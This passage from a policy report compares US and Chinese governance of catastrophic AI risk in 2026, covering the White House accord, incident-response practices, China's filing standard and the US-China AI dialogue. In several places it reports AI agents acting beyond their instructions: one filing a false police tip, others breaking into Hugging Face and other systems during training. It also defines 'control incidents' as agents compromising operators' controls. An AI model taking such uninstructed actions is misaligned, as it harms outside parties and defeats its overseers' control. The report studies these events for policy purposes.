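Apart from the Hugging Face break-in, the known damage was mostly minor. The delays are more worrying, because a company that takes 72 days to notice a false police tip could be as slow to notice a more serious incident.

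### Calls to slow down, and the FTC investigation

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit that month, warning that AI could kill all humans.

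The companies' talk of slowing down led to antitrust suits alleging that the developers had coordinated to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Competitors who agree to produce less usually break the law, and a good motive is a weak defense. An agreement to slow down would be much safer legally if a statute authorized it.

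On September 30, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC had opened an investigation of several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. The agency was expected to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. The FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would form an anticompetitive "moat" around them (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)).

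Ferguson and Trump agreed that the government should enforce existing laws strictly. But Trump repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping new federal legislation and instead asked the industry for "tremendous self-policing."

### The accord of September 29

On September 29, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Palantir's Alex Karp attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism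 and police yourselves."

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
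2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes what doesn't.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The first layer is clearly a response to the summer's events, and it covers training, which most earlier rules barely touched. The structure is also sensible. Large banks manage risk in much the same way, with one group running the controls, another checking them, and both reporting to the board.

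The accord defines no terms, so each company can decide which models count as frontier models and how independent an auditor must be. It sets no deadlines or penalties and does not require anyone to publish an audit or send one to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also creates no common auditor or single method of testing. A signatory could hire an auditor in 2029, show it the controls on one model, file the report with its board and fairly claim to have kept its commitment.

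Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it "may make sense" over time to turn the steps into law. Those meetings could raise antitrust questions, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Compared with the commitments of 2023

The Biden White House had obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September. All six signatories of the new accord except xAI had made those commitments, as had Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir.

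| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 | 6 |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Outside review | Outside experts test the model | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights | No specific promise |
| Sharing information | With governments, other companies and civil society | Among the companies, through regular meetings |
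| Publication | Report models' abilities and limits | None |
| Board of directors | No role | An independent committee |
| Penalty | None | None |

The accord is better on what happens inside a company, but it gives outsiders less to check. Whether a company had published a report on its model's limits was previously visible to them, but they can't see whether a board committee read an audit and acted on it.

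Voluntary commitments can still lead to further oversight. The AI Safety Institute's testing agreements followed the 2023 round, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counted the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" of a national system. But companies also cite such promises as evidence that much of the work is already done, which can weaken the case for a law.

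There is little public evidence of what the signatories have done under the accord. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The best early evidence is Anthropic's handling of the Philadelphia tip, which the company found the day before Amodei signed. It stopped the tests, told the police nine days later and published a detailed report. This was decent conduct, but the accord didn't require the disclosures, and Anthropic might well have made them without the accord.

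### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

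The White House did not release details, so most public information about the group's charter comes from press reports, which Hindustan Times summarizes. Clayton's three vice chairs are Ferguson of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, who warned in the spring against overzealous testing, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

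The group's subjects include biosecurity, the water supply, energy, finance, transportation, agriculture and emergency services. It must report to Trump and his chief of staff within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The deadline is February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement. The group first met in the last week of October. Baker Botts says the group will also consider how existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing.

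The charter reportedly includes a proposal to examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards in their systems. Such a requirement would restore some of the reporting that Trump ended in January 2025, and would go further in one respect, because Biden's order did not require laboratories to report such incidents. Congress could impose the requirement by statute. Trump could also try an executive order based on the Defense Production Act, as Biden did, though his administration would have to defend the legal theory it had abandoned.

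Clayton has said he expects AI governance to develop through dialogue, and he pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC, which he used to run, and the Federal Reserve. Both models are mandatory. Public companies must hire outside auditors and publish the results, and the Federal Reserve sends examiners into banks. If the group borrowed such requirements from either model, its report would go far beyond the accord.

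Democratic Representative Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress, and Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Any recommendations from the group will go to a Congress in which Democrats control both chambers.

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated October 13 and made public on November 5. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and serves as the department's contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It also takes over the work of the AI Task Force announced in January, which was created to challenge state AI laws, so it will coordinate both prosecutions for misuse of AI and lawsuits against states that regulate it.

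### "Super intelligence" in federal documents

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). He ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, public communications and documents that no statute governs. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. According to Crowell & Moring, a recent poll found that 53 percent of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 percent "super intelligence".

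Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The federal government now uses the term for the whole field of AI, including spam filters. *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, explains this for readers who might take the accord's title literally (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The new name has had little effect on agencies' work so far. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office without changing its programs, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. A legal change would come from Congress. Trump asked for draft legislation defining "super intelligence" within 60 days, by November 28. A law that replaced the current definition of AI could change which systems other federal laws cover. If "super intelligence" already meant all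 AI, Congress would also have a harder time writing a rule specifically about superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in less than three years. ABC News carried an Associated Press report on November 8 that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relied on two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so the arrangement is plausible but unconfirmed.

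Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center had little influence on the export control decisions in June, and direct access to the White House might have helped. But it had stopped publishing its assessments, so outsiders would have no original to compare with if officials softened a finding.

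### The incident practices of October 16

On October 16, NIST's CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the government's most direct response to the summer's incidents. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

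The agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies can be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the actions, so what an agent does on a hijacker's instructions does not count. A "near-miss" is an event that falls short of an incident but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

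This is much broader than SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident in California. Cal OES decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold, but the attack would almost certainly be a control incident. The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. A false statement to the police probably breaks an implicit policy, though someone could argue that a message caught by a spam filter wasn't "significant".

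The last three practices concern notification. Companies should tell the parties whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. They should make all legally required reports, such as to CISA or the police, and then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, according to the National Law Review. Where appropriate, they should also inform the public as early as feasible (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

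None of this is binding, but the practices could gain legal force indirectly. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and their definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. The practices might also gain force through SB 53's clause on federal reporting standards, because it covers guidance documents too. The October definitions are broad enough to qualify, but California would also have to be satisfied with the deadlines.

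The TechRadar article objects that the practices are written for laboratories, although most of the organizations harmed in the incidents were not running the agents. Many organizations keep their system logs for only 90 days. Under that policy, Australia learned of the June intrusion six days before the logs would have expired, and a company that Google's agent entered in May may have had no logs left to check. Because logs expire, a promise to notify victims is much less useful without a deadline.

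MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will revise its main handbook on responding to computer incidents, possibly adding a separate part on AI systems that cause harm without any attack, and will study what information organizations need to share.

### Whether self-policing can work

The practical case for the accord is that six rival companies accepted outside audits while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee. Nobody yet knows how to write a good legal standard for supervising agents in training, and a bad one could lock the methods of 2026 into law for years. Companies, by contrast, can change their controls as soon as they learn of a weakness. Zuckerberg said that the layers of audit and review should give people more confidence in the technology.

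Other laws can also make self-policing enforceable to some extent. The FTC has treated broken privacy promises as deception for more than two decades. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the agency could act without a new statute. State attorneys general could bring similar cases.

But the FTC can punish a broken promise only if it can show what the company promised, and "robust internal controls" is so vague that almost any company could claim to have them. The accord's auditors face the same problem. Auditors in Illinois are better off because they can at least check a company against a published safety framework. The signatories could largely fix this by adopting the October practices as a common standard, since those are specific enough that a company could fail to meet them.

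Self-policing also depends on a company knowing what its agents are doing. Anthropic took 72 days to find one false tip, Google needed months to confirm what its agent had done, and OpenAI learned of its most serious incident from the victim. Good auditors might shorten these delays, but they work for the company, and under the accord their reports go no further than its board. By contrast, the government tests cars for crash safety and publishes the results, as ABC News points out.

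Competition also makes the accord hard to keep. A company that holds back a model after a bad audit loses money to rivals that signed nothing, such as Microsoft and Amazon, which don't have even the moral obligation Trump described. In July, the Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had already weakened or dropped promises to pause. The accord has no penalty for breaking it, so a signatory under enough commercial pressure could do the same.

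Enforcement alone is not enough either, because a law with a poor definition can achieve less than a voluntary practice with a good one. SB 53 carried penalties all summer, but its threshold was too high to cover the Hugging Face attack.

The case for a legal requirement is therefore strongest for notification, which needs no agreement about what makes a model safe. The October practices already contain a workable definition of what to report and name the people a company should tell. Congress would have to add a deadline and a fine. Companies would still decide whether an event was "significant", and some would wrongly decide that theirs was not. But under such a law, Philadelphia's police and the Australian government would have had a right to hear about the agents much sooner, and a company that kept quiet would have risked a fine.

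## China's rules for advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Chinese AI companies have had much less room than American ones to regulate themselves. Since August 2023, they have had to pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, which no American law requires. The assessment mainly tests what a model writes about politics, discrimination and other sensitive subjects. Chinese officials and researchers have written in some detail about AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, but mostly in documents that no company has to follow.

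The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also an office of the Communist Party. It already policed online content when ChatGPT appeared, and extended much the same approach to chatbots.

### The Interim Measures of 2023

The CAC and six other central regulators issued the first binding rules on generative AI on July 10, 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). These rules, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect that August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The Chinese law firm Han Kun Law (2023) stressed that they do not cover research or internal uses.

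| Situation | Do the Interim Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot open to the mainland public | Yes |
| A model that other companies' public apps reach through a programming interface | Yes |
| A model still in training or internal testing | No |
| A model that a company uses only for its own work | No |
| A Chinese service offered only to users abroad | No |
| A foreign chatbot offered to people in mainland China | Yes, and the CAC can have it blocked |

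These exemptions matter for catastrophic risk. If agents in a Chinese laboratory broke into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, China's criminal and cybersecurity laws would apply, but the Interim Measures would not, because the developer had not yet offered the model to anyone.

Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values". They may not generate content that endangers national security, incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or spreads false information. They must also take steps against discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. No article mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control, though the national security ban is broad enough to cover instructions for making a nerve agent.

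Providers that discover illegal content must also stop it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. If they discover a user breaking the law with their service, they must restrict that user, keep the records and report the case. A user who asked a chatbot for help with a bomb could therefore be reported to the government.

Regulators can inspect a provider and make it explain its training data and algorithms. The penalties in the Interim Measures are warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem. If the provider refuses to correct it or the case is serious, regulators can suspend the service. Fines come from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

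### The filing procedure

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". These are services that can influence what many people think or bring them together to act. Regulators read the phrase broadly enough to include most public chatbots. The procedure has five steps:

1. The company tests its model against the national standard, or hires an outside evaluator to do it, and writes an assessment report.
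2. It sends the report to the provincial branch of the CAC with supporting material, such as its keyword list, test questions and user agreement.
3. The provincial branch checks the documents, tries out the model and may ask for changes.
4. The CAC in Beijing carries out its own review with other agencies and makes the final decision.
5. The authorities publish the names and filing numbers of the services that pass, and each company displays its number in its product.

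In practice, filing works like a license rather than a notification, because a company that launches a covered service without it risks suspension. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model goes through a simpler local registration.

The Interim Measures set no deadline for reviewing a model. Article 17 also requires companies to file their algorithms under a 2022 regulation, which gives the authorities 30 working days after they receive complete paperwork. Large models go through a separate review that usually takes several months.

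By the CAC's count, 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024 and about 750 by the end of 2025. The financial news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that more passed in 2026, with Shanghai announcing three at the start of June and two in September, and Beijing announcing two in July. Many filed services come from companies far from the frontier that have adapted a model for customers in their own industry. The authorities do not publish the names of services that fail, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

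### What the security assessment tests

The assessment's content comes from a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, so it is formally voluntary. But its introduction lists supporting the filing process as one of its purposes, and an applicant who ignored it would probably have trouble completing the filing.

An appendix to the standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) lists 31 types of risk in five groups. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each type of risk.

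| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions per type | Minimum for the group | Share of a 2,000-question bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | 50 | 400 | 20% |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 | 5% |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 | 7% |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 | 2% |
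| Weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | 0 | None | 0 | 0% |
| Any of the 31 types, as the company chooses | | | 870 | 43.5% |

Of the 1,130 questions the standard assigns to particular types, 850, or 75 percent, concern political and social content. That share slightly overstates the extent of censorship, because the nine types of discrimination include sex, age and health, and the values group also includes violence and pornography. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* points out that regulators in other countries also recognize several of the listed risks, such as bias and the exposure of personal information. Only three types, with a combined minimum of 150 questions, deal directly with subversion, national security and separatism.

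None of the 31 types is about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A company could put questions about explosives under terrorism, or under harm to someone's physical health, and many probably do. But those questions would show only whether the chatbot refuses to answer. To find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon, specialists have to test it with its refusals removed, which the standard does not require.

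Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. A risk type with the minimum 20 questions makes up 1 percent of a 2,000-question bank, or about ten questions in the sample, so a model that failed all ten would lose only one percentage point. If regulators added weapons as a new risk type with the same 20-question minimum, a model that always explained how to make them could still pass. A serious test for catastrophic risk would need a separate pass mark.

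The standard also requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one set, which covers the political and discrimination risks, and no more than 5 percent of those in another, which includes questions about China's political system, history, national image and heroic martyrs. A company therefore can't pass by training its chatbot to avoid all political questions.

Other provisions are mostly meant to protect models and their data from attackers. Companies must check their models for backdoors, audit their code, watch for malicious inputs and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users.

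Many of the companies that have to meet the standard helped write it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. In a note to its translation of the standard, CSET doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models.

TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, came closer to addressing catastrophic risk in an earlier document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that might deceive people or copy themselves and the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it attached no test to this advice. The national standard that grew out of it lists no comparable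 risks, so the subject became slightly less prominent in the rules that companies have to satisfy.

### The AI Safety Governance Frameworks

The same committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* of September 2024 dealt with these risks more directly. It warned that AI could make it easier for non-experts to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might acquire resources on their own, replicate themselves and try to take control from humans.

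The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on September 15, 2025. The national computer emergency response center led the drafting under the CAC's guidance, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). Research organizations and leading companies also took part, Lin (2025) writes in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article for the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says the framework gives technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life.

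*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, finds that the new version discusses catastrophic risk in more depth than the first. The new version warns that the knowledge and skills needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles could spread out of control. The analysis also finds growing concern about the misuse of open-source models, which is notable because China's best-known developers publish their models' weights.

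The framework addresses weapons along with many other concerns, including employment, fertility, education, and emotional dependence on chatbots. It is purely advisory and does not require developers to act on any of these risks.

Sheehan and Singer regard the framework as a roadmap for standards, so it could still influence later rules. Regulators issued the national standard, which doesn't mention weapons, in April 2025, five months before version 2.0 of the framework, so the omission doesn't show that they rejected the framework's warning. A revised standard will be better evidence of how seriously they take the warning.

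### Laws and emergency plans

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. The amendments added an article on AI, the first in a national cybersecurity statute. It directs the state to support research, build computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety regulation. The article is binding, but it assigns tasks only to the government, not to developers. Its main value is that regulators can cite it as the basis for future rules.

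The same amendments raised the maximum fine for the worst cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. The higher limit could apply to an AI company whose poor security led to serious damage, whether or not a model was involved.

In February 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a revised national emergency plan that included AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for. At a Politburo meeting that April, Xi Jinping described the risks of AI as unprecedented and called for early warning and emergency response systems. The plan directs officials, so it has no instructions for developers who lose control of a model.

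Rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since November 2025, require most network operators to report cybersecurity incidents above a set level of severity within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. These deadlines are far shorter than New York's 72 hours. But the duty falls mainly on the operator of the affected network. If an AI agent hacked a hospital, the hospital would have to report it, but the agent's developer might not have to unless its own network was also affected.

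### Company commitments and the Shanghai framework

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous flaws before release, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and can't do. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had joined an international set of commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Like the American commitments of 2023, these promises are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

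The most detailed Chinese work on catastrophic risk is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The laboratory is a state-backed research institute, and Concordia is a Beijing organization that specializes in AI safety. The framework proposes "red lines" that no model should cross and lower "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

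A model below the yellow line can go into normal use. If a model falls between the yellow and red lines, the developer should add safeguards and restrict access. If it is above the red line, the developer should stop developing or deploying it. Western companies' safety frameworks work similarly. No Chinese law requires a developer to adopt such a framework, whereas California's SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to publish their frameworks and follow them.

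The laboratory also tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and found none above a red line. Most fell between the two lines for persuasion and manipulation, and it could not rule out the same for help with biological and chemical weapons. Publishing this gave other Chinese developers a method and some results to compare with their own.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents them in exchanges abroad. Like the American center, it has no power to make a developer hand over a model for testing, but the American center has its own testing staff and agreements with developers.

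| Instrument | Date | Binding on developers? | Treatment of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | In force August 2023 | Yes | Only through general bans, such as content that endangers national security |
| National standard GB/T 45654 | In force November 2025 | Formally no; in practice yes for services that must file | No specific test |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No | Weapons and loss of control |
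| AI article of the Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | No; binds the state | General duty to monitor and assess risk |
| National emergency plan | February 2025 | No; directs officials | AI safety listed as a risk |
| Cybersecurity incident rules | In force November 2025 | Yes, as network operators | Covers the effects of an attack, whatever its cause |
| Industry safety commitments | December 2024 | No | General promises on testing |
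| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia framework | July 2025 | No | Red lines for several catastrophic risks |

### Human-like services, enforcement and the missing AI law

Chinese rules on human-like AI services, which cover chatbots that imitate a person's character and form emotional bonds with users, took effect in July 2026. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and have a human take over when someone threatened suicide. It would also have required a security assessment for services with a million registered users.

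These rules have little to do with mass casualties, but they suggest how an advisory warning can become an obligation. The second safety framework listed emotional dependence on AI as a risk in September 2025, and binding rules on the subject were in force ten months later. This was an easy case because the CAC already had power over consumer services. Rules for models inside laboratories would apply to companies that do not yet serve the public, which the Interim Measures deliberately exempt.

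Enforcement has also concentrated on consumer products. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and software agents, for offenses such as operating without a filing or helping people make deepfakes. An American regulator would struggle to act on that scale. The figure is weak evidence about the oversight of frontier developers, since a small app that makes fake nude images of people poses very different problems from a model trained with 10^26 operations.

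China has relied on rules for particular kinds of service partly because a general AI law has stalled. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. A general law could have placed duties on developers at the training stage. Without one, regulation depends mainly on whether the public can use a service. The Interim Measures have no compute threshold, so a modest customer service chatbot may have to file while a far more capable model kept in a laboratory does not.

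### Concern about catastrophe or control of information

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, argued in *Time* in August 2025 that China takes AI safety seriously. Supporters can point to the pre-release reviews, the emergency plan and a growing body of Chinese research on dangerous capabilities. Tse knows the Chinese debate well, but he also helps shape it, and Concordia AI cowrote the Shanghai framework.

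The other reading is that Chinese regulators mostly want to control information. Matt Sheehan wrote in 2023 that this was a central goal of China's AI rules, and in 2025 Sheehan and Singer still described the Party's focus on information content as "unwavering". But they also treated the new attention to weapons and loss of control as real. Censorship is already required by law, so the technical specialists at several of the framework's drafting bodies have little reason to invent a concern about missiles to justify it.

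A skeptic could argue that the framework is partly diplomatic. The CAC released it in Chinese and English, with a statement promoting cooperation "that transcends borders, sectors, and industries" (reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). Publishing a document for foreign readers is much easier for a government than imposing a binding test that might delay its own companies.

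The information control reading clearly explains the binding rules better. The filing test has hundreds of compulsory questions on political and social content and none specifically on weapons. CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model readily complied with malicious requests under a common jailbreak is at least consistent with this. The evidence on the experts' views favors Tse, because the Shanghai framework goes well beyond anything needed for censorship. The two groups largely describe different parts of the system. They would disagree more sharply if regulators revised the filing standard and left weapons out again.

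China's review system was built for censorship, but it could also help prevent catastrophes. The CAC can already delay a public release, has a procedure that companies know, and employs staff who test models. Adding a test of biological or cyber abilities would require a new standard and better specialists, but probably no new law for public services. The review would still miss models used only internally and, quite possibly, weights that a developer publishes without running a service of its own.

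### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. The Trump administration's AI talks with China grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced on September 24, 2026 that the two sides had discussed AI during their eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the session.

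After Trump and Xi met at the White House that week, American officials announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the talks an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Safak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Bessent suggested more concrete subjects: agents that escape control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

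The White House announcement gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents would justify a message or what each side would share, according to InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. He said the main practical obstacle is that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

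The United States has no such federal requirement. Under China's cybersecurity rules, hacked organizations would report incidents, but the developer whose agent did the hacking might not. If a Chinese company's agent entered an American hospital's systems without causing visible damage, the Chinese government might learn of it no sooner than the US government did. Until one of them knew, neither could use the channel to alert the other.

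Other specialists disagreed about which events should count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that both leaders should quickly learn of anything involving nuclear command systems. Chan's threshold is easier to agree on because neither government would have to admit to minor failures. Triolo's threshold would catch problems earlier, and would have covered the Hugging Face attack if the companies had been in different countries.

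Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be near the limit of what the two countries could agree on. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and neither side wants to reveal much about its best models. He still saw some value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The United States has better tests of dangerous abilities, though companies take them voluntarily, while China has years of practice running a compulsory review, mainly of content. A country that combined those tests with compulsory review would have a fairly strong system.

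Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

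Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would be a large extension of the November 2024 agreement, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The reported agreement rests mainly on Bessent's account, and the word "major" could exclude many drone operations and cyberattacks.

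Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers, and Beijing objected. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two governments still scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27, within the White House's deadline, to work out further details of their cooperation.

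## Whether US governance of catastrophic risk still exceeds China's

On November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department's new chip rule took effect. It extends American export controls to some overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Operators already providing such services must get permission by February 17, 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing.

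The rule continues a policy of reserving the best chips and models for the United States and its allies. Much of the argument for that policy is military or commercial, but part of it is about safety and rests on the assumption that the country with the most dangerous technology should govern it best.

### What the claim of superiority needs

Chip controls can determine who trains frontier models because training depends on huge, visible data centers and on chips from very few suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this concentration would let international governance focus on five to ten companies. It considers four institutions, including a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

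Dario Amodei argued in his September essay that democracies can slow down for safety only by as much as their lead over China, so they should keep that lead "as large as possible". If Chinese models are eight months behind, as CAISI estimated in May, American developers could in principle spend up to eight months on extra precautions before a Chinese company passed them.

The controls make the world safer only if they preserve the American lead, American developers use some of that lead for safety, and those developers work under better rules on catastrophic risk than their Chinese rivals. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that anyone would use the lead this way. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. The policies seemed to imply that a larger lead is always better, in which case there would never be a time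 to slow down. Her objection is serious, but it would not matter much if American rules were already strict. Which country has the stricter rules has changed several times since 2024.

### State rules and company habits

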